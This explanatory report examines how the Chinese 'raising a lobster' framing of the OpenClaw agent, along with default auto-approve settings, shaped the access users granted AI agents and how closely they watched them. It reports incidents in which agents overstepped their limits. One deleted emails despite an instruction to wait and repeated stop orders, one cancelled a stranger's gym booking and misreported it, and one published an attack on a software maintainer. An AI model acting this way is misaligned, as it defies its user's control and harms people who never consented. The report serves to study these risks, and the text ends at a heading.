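# How viral consumer framings of AI agents shape what users let them do unsupervised

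## AI agents, permissions and the ways people describe them

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by acting on files, accounts, websites or devices, rather than only answering in text. A framing is the way people name, describe or present an agent, as distinct from what it can do. In early 2026, people in China who installed the agent OpenClaw said they were "raising a lobster", a framing that spread very widely. The question is whether people who think of an agent as a pet to feed and train let it into more of their accounts and watch it less closely. No known experiment has randomly assigned people to a pet-like or nurturing description and then recorded what they let an agent do, so most of the evidence is indirect.

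### One errand, from instruction to deletion

*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Wan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from chatbots by where the work happens and when the user can review it. A chatbot asked to fix a software bug returns a patch for the user to inspect. An agent given the same task reads the project's files, edits them, runs the tests and submits the result under the user's credentials, with few points along the way at which anyone checks the work.

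Definitions share this core but differ in what else they require. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, counts any AI system with tools that let it act, such as by running code or sending messages. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition for the 30 products it catalogues. An agent must work with little supervision, pursue a broad goal through several steps, cope with vague instructions, and be able to change things on a computer as well as read them.

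Clearing an inbox shows the difference between a chatbot and an agent. A chatbot can suggest sorting rules or comment on messages that the user pastes in, but the user does the deleting. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta (alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend), gave the job to the agent OpenClaw. Willison (2026) reproduced her account and a screenshot of the exchange. After the agent had worked well on a small "toy" inbox, Yue pointed it at her real one, asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to".

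When the agent searched the real mailbox, the inbox's size triggered compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier conversation to fit the model's limited working memory. The condensed version left out the instruction to wait. The agent then began trashing all mail older than 15 February that was not on a keep list, and issued commands to repeat this until the old mail was gone. At 6:00 pm Yue asked from her phone what was going on. By 6:03 she had typed three orders to stop, but the commands kept running. She ran to the Mac mini, the desktop computer that hosted the agent, and regained control only by killing all the processes on it, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

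Users can often recover deleted email for a while, but they can't take back a message once it is sent. Anthropic gives sending an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action. It judged 0.8% of the agent actions in its sample to be irreversible. That rate is low per action, but one long task can involve many actions.

### OpenClaw and the lobster

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger began as a weekend project in late 2025. It runs on the user's own computer or a rented server and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. It turns the output of a language model the user chooses into commands, and can use whatever accounts, files and credentials the user gives it. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) describes the usual workflow, in which the agent gathers messages from the connected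 channels, combines them with stored preferences, looks up related project material through plug-ins, and prepares replies through outside communication tools. The launch post on the OpenClaw site sums up the appeal as "Your assistant. Your machine. Your rules." When the agent runs on the user's own computer, it shares that computer with the user's other files and programs.

The lobster comes from the logo. Steinberger first called the program Clawd, a pun on Claude and claw, and the red cartoon lobster stayed through two name changes. Chinese users nicknamed the program "little lobster", or crayfish, and running it became known as *yǎng lóngxiā*. Sinica Podcast's *Our phrase of the week is* explains that the verb *yǎng* applies to bringing up children, keeping pets and nurturing habits. The owner "feeds" the lobster with tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, and "trains"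 it by adding skills.

### What a user can set

Users first limit what an agent can do by choosing which accounts to connect. For example, an agent without access to a mailbox cannot delete the emails in it, even if something goes wrong later.

An agent must sometimes show a permission prompt, which is a request that the user approve or refuse one action before the agent takes it. In OpenClaw, the user can allow the command once, always allow it, or deny it. OpenClaw's *Permission modes* lists five settings for commands on the user's machine.

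| Mode | What happens when the agent tries to run a command |
|---|---|
| deny | The software blocks it |
| allowlist | It runs if it is on a list of approved commands; otherwise the software refuses it without asking |
| ask | It runs if it is on the list; otherwise the user gets a prompt |
| auto | It runs if it is on the list; otherwise an AI reviewer decides, and passes doubtful cases to the user |
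| full | It runs, with no prompt |

Auto-approve is a setting that lets the agent act without asking the user each time. Full mode is the clearest example, and auto mode comes close to it for low-risk commands. OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* uses "YOLO" ("you only live once") to mean running with no prompts at all, and recommends this only in environments that are already trusted.

This is also the default for new users. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, unless the user changes the settings, commands on their own machine don't have to match the list and trigger no ordinary prompt; only a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, starts from "deny". The copy of the page shipped with a May 2026 release of OpenClaw explicitly called YOLO the default. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally prompted users for each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026)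 announced that from 14 August new sessions on its individual and team plans would run in a mode where an automated check blocks risky actions and allows the rest. Most other Claude apps were to follow in late October. Two products that attract the same level of interest can therefore start with quite different access, before any user has made a decision.

A setting also works differently from a request. Yue's condition was part of the conversation, so compaction could drop it. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had also deleted every "be proactive" line she could find in the agent's instruction files beforehand. Those files are text for the model to read, and a Chinese set-up guide by Datawhale warns that one of them, the file of notes on tools, is advisory and does not control access. The host machine, however, enforces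 OpenClaw's command approvals outside the conversation, so a prompt on every command would have held up the first deletion until Yue answered.

The remaining controls are reading the record of what the agent did and stopping it, but not every product offers both. Staufer and colleagues found detailed records of actions in 10 of their 30 agents and summarised reasoning in another 6. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop them, while 4 had none despite running on their own. Even a documented stop may fail. Yue could give orders through a chat window, but stopping the agent took access to the computer.

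### Granted scope and exercised oversight

Granted scope is the accounts, files, money and actions a user allows an agent to access. Exercised oversight is how much the user actually checks, refuses or interrupts what the agent does, either while it works or afterwards. A user can give an agent a whole mailbox and read the log every evening, or give it one folder and never check the log. People tend to conflate scope with oversight, as if granting more access meant checking less.

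In Anthropic's records of Claude Code, more experienced users let the agent do more without asking, but they also interrupted it more often. The records predate the change of default, so users who wanted fewer approval prompts had to choose that setting. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent on 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), and more experienced users did so on about 9%.

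Anthropic reads this as a change of method, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but approving each step was itself oversight, and auto-approve removes it, so total oversight may have dropped even as interruptions rose. Not every interruption is a safety check, either. In 32% of them users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the rise, stating that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The people who reach 750 sessions are also the ones who liked the product enough to stay. Still, giving an agent broad permissions does not prove that nobody is supervising it.

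An agent's permissions can also be formally narrow while its user barely supervises it. Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts, in a post arguing for fewer prompts. Most of the approved commands were probably harmless, but a user who approves prompts without reading them exercises almost no oversight.

*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* predicts that users will delegate more to the agent because it is convenient, even as they grow used to its summaries and stop checking the steps in between. Yue's move from the toy inbox to the real one fits the prediction about delegation, since she gave the agent more access after it had succeeded with lower stakes. Her case does not fit the prediction about oversight, because she was watching the agent and told it to stop within minutes.

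### The framings in circulation

The pet or creature framing is more than a social media joke, because OpenClaw's makers built it into the product. Codecademy's *Open Claw Tutorial* walks the beginner to an option labelled "Hatch". A new agent then follows OpenClaw's *BOOTSTRAP.md template*, a script with the title "Birth Sequence" that opens with "You just woke up" and leads through a name, a "vibe", an emoji and a portrait. An earlier version of the OpenClaw script also had user and agent settle what kind of creature it was. The mascot, Molty, has pronouns and a "soul document" in the official OpenClaw lore. The last step of the current script matters most here. If the installer has found matching add-ons, the agent asks whether the user wants the "minimal set or maximum convenience". A decision about scope thus arrives moments after the user has picked the creature's face. (Add-ons by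 outside developers need a separate yes for each.)

Describing an agent as a child or trainee is similar to describing it as a pet, and the Chinese verb covers both. Reuters' *OpenClaw Craze Turns Ordinary Chinese into 'Lobster' Farmers* (2026) describes Fan Xinquan, a 60-year-old retired electronics worker in Beijing who was training a "lobster" to organise specialised industry knowledge. A nurturing frame casts the user as someone who raises, feeds or trains the agent, whether the agent is described as an animal or a child.

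Businesses prefer to describe agents as employees. The management professor Fang, in *China's OpenClaw craze*, writes of a company's "digital workforce", and UNU's *The Lobster in the Machine* describes gstack, a set-up for Claude Code that divides one agent into 15 roles, including a chief executive, an engineering manager and a security officer. Other people speak of an agent as a teammate, or as a friend or romantic partner, a framing more familiar from companion chatbots. Still others describe it as a plain tool with little or no personality. Some companies promise autonomy in a product's name, and the best-known example is Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. The names of settings also affect how an agent comes across. "YOLO", "full" and "Skip all approvals", the label in Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide*, all mean that the agent does not stop to ask permission, but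 they do not sound equally risky.

Partial data show how common these pictures were before the lobster, at least in the United States. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected nearly 12,000 metaphors for AI between May 2023 and August 2024. About 10% described a tool, 8% an assistant, 4% a child, 2% a friend and 2% an animal. The metaphors, together with the warmth, competence and human likeness they implied, predicted trust in AI (r² = 0.21, where 1 would be perfect prediction) and willingness to adopt it (0.18), compared with 0.12 and 0.10 for demographics and AI use alone. But people who already like AI may choose kinder metaphors, and the best predictors of attitudes were "god", "brain" and "thief", not the child or the animal. Respondents were also describing AI in general and were not asked what they would let an agent do.

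A framing could change who adopts an agent, what those people let it access, or how closely they supervise it. There is at least testimony for an effect on adoption. Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) reports that the phrase went viral and helped spur uptake. An effect on adoption alone could still change average levels of access and supervision. If the lobster joke attracts retirees and students who have never seen a permission setting, and the agent runs without prompts by default, average access rises and average supervision may fall, even though no individual has become more trusting. An effect on access would mean that the same person connects more accounts to a "lobster" than to a "command-line agent". An effect on supervision could go either way, since people who think of the agent as a pet may feel they need to look after it.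 A finding that "lobster" owners check their agents less than programmers do would not by itself show that the word changed anybody's behaviour.

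## The lobster craze of 2026 and what users handed over

In China the phrase "raising a lobster" spread in the same few weeks as city grants, public installation events, paid home installers and talk of easy money. Any of these could have led people to give an agent more access, so anyone who blames the phrase has to rule them out first.

### From release to queue

Steinberger released the program in November 2025, and it changed its name twice before most people in China had heard of it. According to ThaiCERT's *OpenClaw* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, the program dropped its original name, ClawdBot, because of a conflict with Anthropic over Claude, and then dropped Moltbot because criminals impersonated the project. The notice also records a Thai nickname for the final version, "Nong Kung", roughly "little shrimp".

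In mid-February 2026 Steinberger joined OpenAI and moved the project to a foundation. The big Chinese cloud companies then rushed out their own versions, Global Voices reports. Some enthusiasts had started earlier. Strait Herald's *突然爆火的AI“龙虾* (2026) describes a small AI company in Xiamen whose founder, Huang Yanyan, used to work in real estate. Huang's team first tried OpenClaw on 1 February and was teaching classes on it by the end of the month. On 5 March it held a sharing session at short notice, expecting about 30 people, but 200 came, including parents with children, students from out of town, business owners and investors.

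The next day nearly 1,000 people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have OpenClaw installed on their laptops. *‘Raise a lobster’* (Gordon, 2026) lists students, retirees and office workers among them. Tencent's engineers stood behind folding tables and configured one machine at a time. Xiong writes in *Raising Claws* that the absurdity of the scene "was the point". Guiyang Evening News' *全网刷屏的“龙虾”劝你不要盲目跟风* (2026) described the people in the queue as waiting to "adopt". Baidu held similar events in Beijing over the following two weeks. *Preventing Safety Hazards in Utilizing Open-source AI Agent* (Qi, 2026) reports that "Have you 'raised lobsters'?" had become "social currency" in AI circles.

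A child's request is the best evidence that the phrase "raising a lobster" itself drew someone in. Huang Rongsheng, an architect at Baidu's smart-device unit, told an audience that OpenClaw had taken over the parents' group chats at his daughter's primary school. He said his daughter had seen him raising a lobster every day and asked, "Can I have one too?" It is hard to imagine a child asking for a command-line agent, though the story, reported by Reuters, comes from a Baidu employee speaking at a Baidu event.

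Adults had more practical demonstrations to go on. Xinmin Weekly (2026) calls the entrepreneur Fu Sheng practically the chief spokesman for lobster raising. Fu had broken a leg skiing over the Spring Festival and ran the agent from bed. In front of 550,000 livestream viewers, it set up a news briefing for nine every morning, updated a public website, and opened the desktop version of WeChat to message contacts Fu had picked. Viewers thus saw an agent use someone's personal messaging account and publish to the web, and saw it work. (The website then went down because too many people visited it.)

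Nobody has a good count of OpenClaw users. The security firm SecurityScorecard ranked China first in the world for installations, according to *OpenClaw AI mania in China*. Shanghai Jian Qiao University's safety notice, *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, cites monitoring data showing more than 340,000 copies worldwide exposed to the public internet. Both figures count installations, so a rented server that its owner has forgotten counts the same as one in daily use.

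### Grants, tokens and house calls

Some local governments subsidized the craze and named their policies after it. Fang lists the "Ten Lobster Policies" of Shenzhen's Longgang district and the "Twelve Lobster Policies" of Wuxi's high-tech zone, which offered computing subsidies of up to 4 million and 5 million yuan. Gordon reports that a "one-person company" in Longgang could receive up to 10 million yuan ($1.4 million), and Reuters found local governments offering up to 20 million a year. These figures probably describe different schemes, and all are maximum amounts for businesses. Individual users would receive none of this money, but they could reasonably conclude that the authorities approved of the craze.

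Companies had their own reasons to promote raising lobsters, including selling the tokens that every lobster uses. In the middle of the craze, Zhipu, one of the AI companies that ran training events, raised its token prices by 20% on a model tuned for OpenClaw. ifanr's *OpenClaw史上最大更新来了，快凉的龙虾拿到了大结果* (2026) cites an April tally of at least 14 leading Chinese firms with lobster products, or more than 20 counting hosting, security and add-on services.

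*From stock tips to blind dates* also names speculation, the lure of quick gains, curiosity and fear of missing the latest craze as users' motives. One user reported earning 4,000 yuan in a day of simulated trading on OpenClaw's share tips. An engineer who invested 15,000 yuan of real money with its help ended the day 400 yuan down. In both cases the human seems to have placed the trades, so these stories are stronger evidence that people relied on the agent's advice than that anyone gave it access to a brokerage account. The blogger Yuan Guoxing, quoted by Global Voices, said people who installed a lobster worried that they couldn't afford to "feed" it, while people who didn't worried about falling behind. Yuan estimated that feeding one cost 30 to 80 yuan a month with a cheap domestic model and hundreds of yuan a day with a top one.

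Almost at once, freelancers began offering to install the program for people who could not do it themselves. On the second-hand marketplace Xianyu, Xiong found them asking 100 to 200 yuan for remote installation and 500 yuan (about $72) or more for a house call.

### Who chose the settings

No survey shows what access ordinary Chinese users gave their agents in those weeks, but someone other than the user was often in a position to choose that access.

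The first choice was preset in the software, which by default ran commands without the usual approval prompts. An expert from China's industry ministry, cited by Xinmin Weekly, identified its high default system permissions and weak security configuration as the weakness attackers could exploit. Users who accepted the defaults gave it broad permissions, whether or not the lobster framing had influenced them.

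A paid installer made further choices, which the customer could not easily check, having hired help because the settings were hard to follow. The Jian Qiao notice treats this as a separate risk. It warns that a user who pays someone to "open the door" may be letting in a thief who plants malicious software or steals the keys to paid accounts. Even an honest installer makes the effect of framing harder to study, because the permissions were set by a freelancer who wanted the agent to work and to get to the next job, not by the user.

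Tutorials gave users settings to copy in bulk. Shanghai University of Finance and Economics' *火爆全网的大龙虾* promises a working agent in ten minutes and connects it to Feishu, a workplace chat and document app. At the permissions step, readers paste in a ready-made list, which includes reading and writing files, and grant everything on it at once. They would need to understand each entry to know which to remove. The guide's title uses two framings for the agent, "big lobster" and "digital employee".

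Guiyang Evening News compared installing the agent locally to raising a crayfish in your own kitchen, with all the data on your own computer, and called this "safe and reassuring". It compared a hosted version to a crayfish boarding station, where a big company looks after the animal and keeps the data on its servers, so it suits jobs that aren't private. The comparison is sound on the vendor's access to data, but a local agent runs on the same computer as the user's family photos, saved passwords and tax files, and the official warnings were mostly about that. A reader who took the comparison at its word could have chosen the riskier arrangement because it sounded like home. The article doesn't show that anyone did, but researchers could test whether the pet comparison leads users to give agents wider access in this way.

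The same article told readers that if they fed the crayfish credits and taught it rules, it would become more and more obedient. Xinmin Weekly wrote that the user's "nurturing" would help the agent know its owner better, or grow more like them. It tied this to a real feature of OpenClaw, which keeps its memories in files on the user's computer. This helps with oversight because the user can open, correct or delete the files, though it is unknown whether many people did so. The promise of growing obedience is harder to defend, since the model may not follow what the files say.

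So the framing had less opportunity to influence which permissions users granted than the craze suggests. Where an installer, a preset or a pasted list set the permissions, users made no choice for the word "lobster" to influence. The word could still have drawn them to the queue, or left them too relaxed to change anything later.

### Warnings about lobsters

The authorities issued warnings within days of the Shenzhen queue. On 11 March a vulnerability platform under the industry ministry published "six dos and six don'ts", which Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) summarises as advice to use official updates, strictly limit exposure to the internet, and give a program only the permissions its job requires (least privilege). The same day Bloomberg reported that government agencies and state-owned companies had received warnings not to install OpenClaw on work devices. *Guidelines released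 to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) describes a longer set that the national emergency response centre and a cybersecurity association issued on 22 March, with separate advice for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers.

The ministry's own advice used the nickname. The text in Huanqiu's *工信部:使用“龙虾”“六要六不要”!* puts "lobster" in brackets after OpenClaw in the title, then refers to companies deploying "lobsters". The guidance is otherwise ordinary security practice. It advises offices to run the agent on a separate part of the network and keep full logs of what it does. It advises developers to use a virtual machine or a sandbox, deny the agent administrator rights, list dangerous commands it may not run, and require human approval for important operations. Another notice in Huanqiu said that industrial firms should in principle not give OpenClaw system-level permissions,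 because it could ignore an operator's legitimate orders and disrupt production.

Newspapers played with the idiom more freely. China Daily's *Security calls for safe-clipping 'lobster' claws* (2026) gave a security warning a joking headline, and also praised lobster raising for letting people without coding skills build applications. Li Hongxue, a data security specialist at a finance company, told Reuters that the central government's warnings and the local governments' actions looked "contradictory". The word "lobster" now appeared in a subsidy scheme, a product name and a security bulletin. Comparing users by how often they heard the word would therefore be an unreliable test of its effect, because those who heard it most often in March 2026 may also have heard the most warnings.

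To follow the ministry's advice on human approval, home users also had to find and change a setting that OpenClaw left open by default, and those who had paid for a house call were the least likely to manage it. Many users switched to Chinese hosted versions, which they saw as safer or easier to control, according to Global Voices. This suggests the warnings changed where people ran their agents, but it is little evidence of how closely people watched them.

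### The cooling and the August release

TMTPost's *龙虾之父，困在了龙虾里* collected figures on the decline.

| Measure | During the craze | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to OpenClaw's page on GitHub, the code-sharing site | about 28.8 million at the peak | 14.2 million in April; under 10 million before the August release |
| New GitHub stars (users' bookmarks) | about 5,900 a day in February and March | about 800 a week in late August |
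| Weekly downloads from npm, a software library | over 1.5 million in mid-March | back to the level before the craze |

Downloads and stars come mostly from people who write software, and automated systems add to the download count, so the table is a poor guide to how many retirees gave up. For retirees, the evidence is the trade in paid removals. This trade overlapped with paid installation, although TMTPost describes a cycle of installation in February and removal by April. Guiyang Evening News reported a removal price of 199 yuan on 11 March, five days after the Shenzhen queue, and Gordon reported the same service that week.

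Fear of the agent was only one of several reasons people left. In a post titled "Goodbye OpenClaw", quoted by Reuters, a user of the social platform Rednote complained of spending tens or hundreds of yuan on tokens and getting a heap of useless data. On 4 April Anthropic told subscribers that their Claude plans would no longer cover use through outside tools such as OpenClaw, and TMTPost says this multiplied the cost for the many people who ran their lobsters on Claude. Large companies were also releasing office agents that did most of the same work with less trouble. ifanr adds that once the excitement wore off, many ordinary users could not think of a task that justified leaving a computer on all day.

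On 31 August, after nearly seven weeks without a stable release, OpenClaw released version 2026.8.1, which it calls OpenClaw 2.0. The new installer looks for AI subscriptions and keys already on the computer, configures what it can, and leaves out settings that a beginner doesn't need yet. The agent now asks for passwords through a masked box, which keeps them out of the chat and away from the model. Users can approve a single action within an automated task, and must approve it again if the task or its scope changes. Add-ons show their source and capabilities before installation, and those that contain executable code and come from arbitrary sources need an extra confirmation. The software also blocks any set-up that would expose the agent to the internet without a login.

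The same release that gave users better controls also lets the agent do more. It can now operate a paired desktop, control an Android phone if the user turns that on, join Teams and Zoom meetings as a guest, and start work when a matching email arrives. It also needs less upkeep from users, because it can tidy its own long-term memory in the background, keep a "Dream Diary", and turn methods that worked into new skills. ifanr observes that users used to keep teaching the lobster, but it is gradually starting to teach itself. If the upkeep had been making users pay attention to the agent, they now have less reason to.

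### How a craze moves people

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* that sensible people may ignore their own information and copy those ahead of them. This could explain why a queue attracts more people.

Suppose an agent is equally likely to be worth installing or not, and each person has a private hint that is right two times in three. People choose one after another and can see earlier choices but not earlier hints. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced follows their own hint, so the first two people both follow theirs. If both install, the third person can infer that both hints were favourable. Even if the third person's own hint is unfavourable, the odds are still 2 to 1 that the agent is worth installing, so they install it whatever their hint. Their choice therefore reveals nothing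 new, and everyone later is in the same position.

If the agent is not worth installing, the first two people both get misleadingly good hints with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and both get correct bad ones with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. In the remaining 4/9 of cases, the hints cancel out and the next pair starts afresh. So the chance that the whole queue ends up installing is 1/9 ÷ (1/9 + 4/9), or one in five. That is better than one person deciding alone, who would be wrong one time in three. But a queue of a thousand people looks as if they had all pooled their hints, and a thousand people who did that would almost never get it wrong.

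Cascades are also fragile because they rest on what the first few people knew. A credible public warning or a friend's token bill can reverse one. Weekly downloads peaked around the week the ministry issued its advice, but prices, competitors and boredom were also pushing them down, so nobody can say how much of the drop was due to the advice.

How much people influence each other's permission settings depends on which choices they can see. The crowd outside Tencent could see others installing, but not which accounts they connected or whether they left the prompts off. A cascade of this kind can therefore fill the queue without showing anyone in it how to configure an agent. Fu Sheng's livestream and the pasted permission list are different because they showed the access itself, which people could then copy.

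Luck also affects what goes viral. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, set up a website where visitors could listen to unfamiliar songs and download them. Some visitors saw how often others had downloaded each song, and the researchers split these visitors into separate groups whose counts grew independently. Seeing the counts made popular songs more popular, and different songs took off in different groups. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but results otherwise varied widely. These findings suggest that the success of "raising a lobster" is weak evidence that the phrase had special appeal, since a different joke or agent might have caught on instead.

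A craze can also do measurable harm. *Death by Pokémon GO*, by Faccio and McConnell, used police accident reports from Tippecanoe County, Indiana, to compare crashes before and after the release of Pokémon GO, a phone game that sends players to real places. Crashes rose disproportionately near PokéStops, where people could play while driving. The result held up when the researchers checked it against the game's "Gyms", where people could not play from a moving car. This was a much better test than any available for OpenClaw, because the game had a launch date, its locations differed in one relevant respect, and the police kept the records for other reasons.

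Pokémon GO is only a partial comparison for agents. It drew drivers' eyes away from the road they needed to watch, but a person playing with a lobster is watching the agent itself, at least while it is new. The comparison may fit better later, when the novelty has worn off and the user has stopped watching an agent that is still running.

### Three accidents

In February 2026 three well-documented accidents began to accumulate, all of them with OpenClaw and none with a known link to the Chinese craze.

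Summer Yue gave her agent access to her real mailbox and asked it only for suggestions, but it deleted her email. She was watching as it happened and could not stop it from her phone. The agent had worked on a test inbox for weeks and had gained her trust on small tasks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. That is fairly clearly why she gave it access to the real one. Earlier success is an ordinary reason to trust something, and nothing in her account suggests that she thought of the agent as a pet.

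Andrew Bird, in Australia, wanted a place in popular gym classes. In *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, he says he gave his agent permission to act for him in the gym's booking system. The agent found that the system let it do things no member should be able to do, such as book far ahead of the permitted window. Bird was fourth on a waiting list and asked whether it was possible to move him to the top. The agent removed the person in first place, called this a test, and told him he had "moved from #4 to #3 already", according to the press report quoted in *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026). When Bird asked the agent to reverse this, it could not restore the other member's place.

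Bird had asked a question, and the agent acted on it. He was reading its messages, but each one reached him after the agent had acted. He had granted access to a website whose limits he took for granted, so he had no reason to think a booking errand would let him cancel strangers' reservations. The press covered the story in August, although the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* dates it to 30 April. In his own post, Bird says that the agent could remove other members, but not that it had done so. Users' accounts of their own accidents can leave out the worst part. Bird still thinks such permissions are "worth granting", and says that the generosity that made the agent useful also gave it "room to overachieve".

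In February, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the widely used charting library matplotlib, rejected a code contribution from the third agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun. The agent researched him and published a long blog post attacking his reputation. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh later printed a statement from the agent's anonymous operator, who had set it up to find and fix bugs in scientific software as a "social experiment". To protect personal data, the operator ran the agent in an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, but the agent could still post on GitHub and publish a blog without review.

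The operator had asked the agent to blog often, so that they could read about its work there instead of getting messages. When the agent did report a comment, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The operator did not read the attack before it went up, responded to the backlash by telling the agent to "act more professional", and left it running for six days. Shambaugh, the target of the attack, puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. He gives his evidence for each estimate. If the operator did direct the attack, the case is not evidence about supervision.

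This operator saw the agent as something other than a pet. The agent's personality file called it a "scientific programming God" and told it not to "stand down", though the agent may have edited some of the file itself. Shambaugh thinks the file primed the agent for drama, which would be an effect on the model rather than on the operator. A person who sees an agent as an experiment has a reason to let it run and see what happens, and Shambaugh suspects that this is why nobody shut this one down.

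In both the gym case and the matplotlib case, the person harmed had never agreed to anything. People who ask what users let agents do tend to think of the user's own files, which the Rathbun operator had protected well.

### The joke and its company

People in China did treat the agent as a pet. They gave it wide access to their computers only in the sense that such access was the default, and there is almost no evidence that they stopped worrying about it. Fang judged that for most individuals, raising lobsters was still mainly entertainment and experimentation. If so, many of these agents had broad permissions and very little to do.

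The accidents abroad show that an agent can overstep even when its user doesn't use the Chinese idiom. Yue called hers "your OpenClaw", Bird called his a bot, and the Rathbun operator cast the agent as a god. The idiom may still contribute to such accidents without being necessary for them. These users are also not a clean comparison group, because they ran the same program, with the same lobster logo and weak defaults. Willison (2026), in a note on the Shambaugh case, spotted a row of crustacean emoji on the Rathbun agent's profile. The cases became public because they were striking, because one user works on AI safety and because one victim writes well. Three such cases can't give a rate for any country. Analyses of Reddit posts by OpenClaw users cover more people, though these people also chose to post.

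A fair comparison would need the same agent, with the same defaults and price, under two descriptions. The craze came close to offering the reverse, with one description applied to two different agents. In late February a rival called Hermes Agent appeared, which had a built-in sandbox and by default asked for approval before running dangerous commands. According to TMTPost, its Chinese fans kept the verb "raising" and spoke of moving "from raising shrimp to raising horses".

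## Why a playful or caring description might loosen supervision, or tighten it

Calling an agent a lobster might make its user careless with it or inclined to fuss over it. Both are plausible, for reasons that come mostly from research on other subjects, such as autopilots, home robots, flat-pack furniture and pets. These reasons have different implications for how much users let the agent do and how closely they supervise it, so a good enough study could tell them apart.

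### Trust that fits the task

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) distinguishes misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Misuse is relying on a machine too much, which leads operators to monitor it poorly or let it bias their decisions. Disuse is neglecting a machine that would have helped, often because false alarms have put people off. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a job without considering what that leaves the human to do, which arguably includes shipping an agent with its approval prompts turned off.

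Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, and it doesn't always follow from trust. Someone may trust a machine but find it too much bother to switch on. Trust matters most when the machine is too complicated to understand fully. One of their examples is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

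Trust calibration is the match between how far a person relies on a system and how reliable it is for that task. Suppose that checking one of an agent's actions takes a minute, and that an error which slips through takes 30 minutes to repair. Checking is then worthwhile if the agent errs more than once in 30 actions, or in other words if it is right less than about 96.7% of the time. (For simplicity, a check catches every error, and an error caught in time costs nothing.)

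Suppose checking an action takes one minute and each unchecked error loses the user 30. If the agent is right 95% of the time but the user believes it is right 99% of the time, the user won't check. Over 100 actions, the user will lose 150 minutes to five errors, when checking everything would have taken 100, so over-trust wastes 50 minutes. If the agent is right 99% of the time but the user believes 95%, the user will spend 100 minutes on checks to avoid one 30-minute error, so under-trust wastes 70 minutes.

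In this example, a flattering name that raised the user's estimate of the agent's accuracy from 80% to 90% would change nothing, because checking saves time at both levels. Raising the estimate from 96% to 97% would end the checking, because it would no longer save time. The cut-off also depends on the task. If an error took ten hours to fix, checking would save time unless the agent was right in more than 599 of every 600 actions. Lee and See therefore want trust to be specific to each function of a machine. A flattering name covers the whole agent, so if it affects trust at all, it probably does so for sorting newsletters and paying bills alike.

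A name can affect trust without telling users how often an agent makes mistakes. Lee and See describe how people can judge a thing without calculation, either by its category and what they hear about it or by how it makes them feel. In one experiment Lee and See review, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that false alarms were rarer than they really were counteracted this. In another, operators who had read a description of a system's purpose started out with a lot of faith in it. Trust based on a category can collapse when something abnormal happens, but by then the user may already have given the agent access to their mailbox.

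*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) summarises the classic view that people are more likely to delegate when they trust the automation more than their own ability. A retiree who has never used a command line may therefore hand over a task with only modest trust in the agent, because they have little confidence that they could do it themselves.

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) reports that researchers usually test trust calibration by changing how trustworthy an AI tool is and measuring how much people rely on it, often by counting how many of its predictions they follow. An agent that has already acted, for example by sending an email, offers no prediction to follow, so the access people grant it and the checks they make are better measures. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes that the trust people report can differ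 from the trust they show in their behavior, so asking users how much they trust their agent is a poor substitute.

Complacency is the tendency to watch a usually reliable system too little. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Agent use often meets these conditions, since people delegate chores so they can do something else, and they may then miss the agent's eventual error. Oversight will therefore probably fall after an agent has worked well for a while, whatever people call it. A trusting disposition does not necessarily make people worse at catching errors. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4% of automation failures, against 18.7% for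 low scorers.

### What a cute face does

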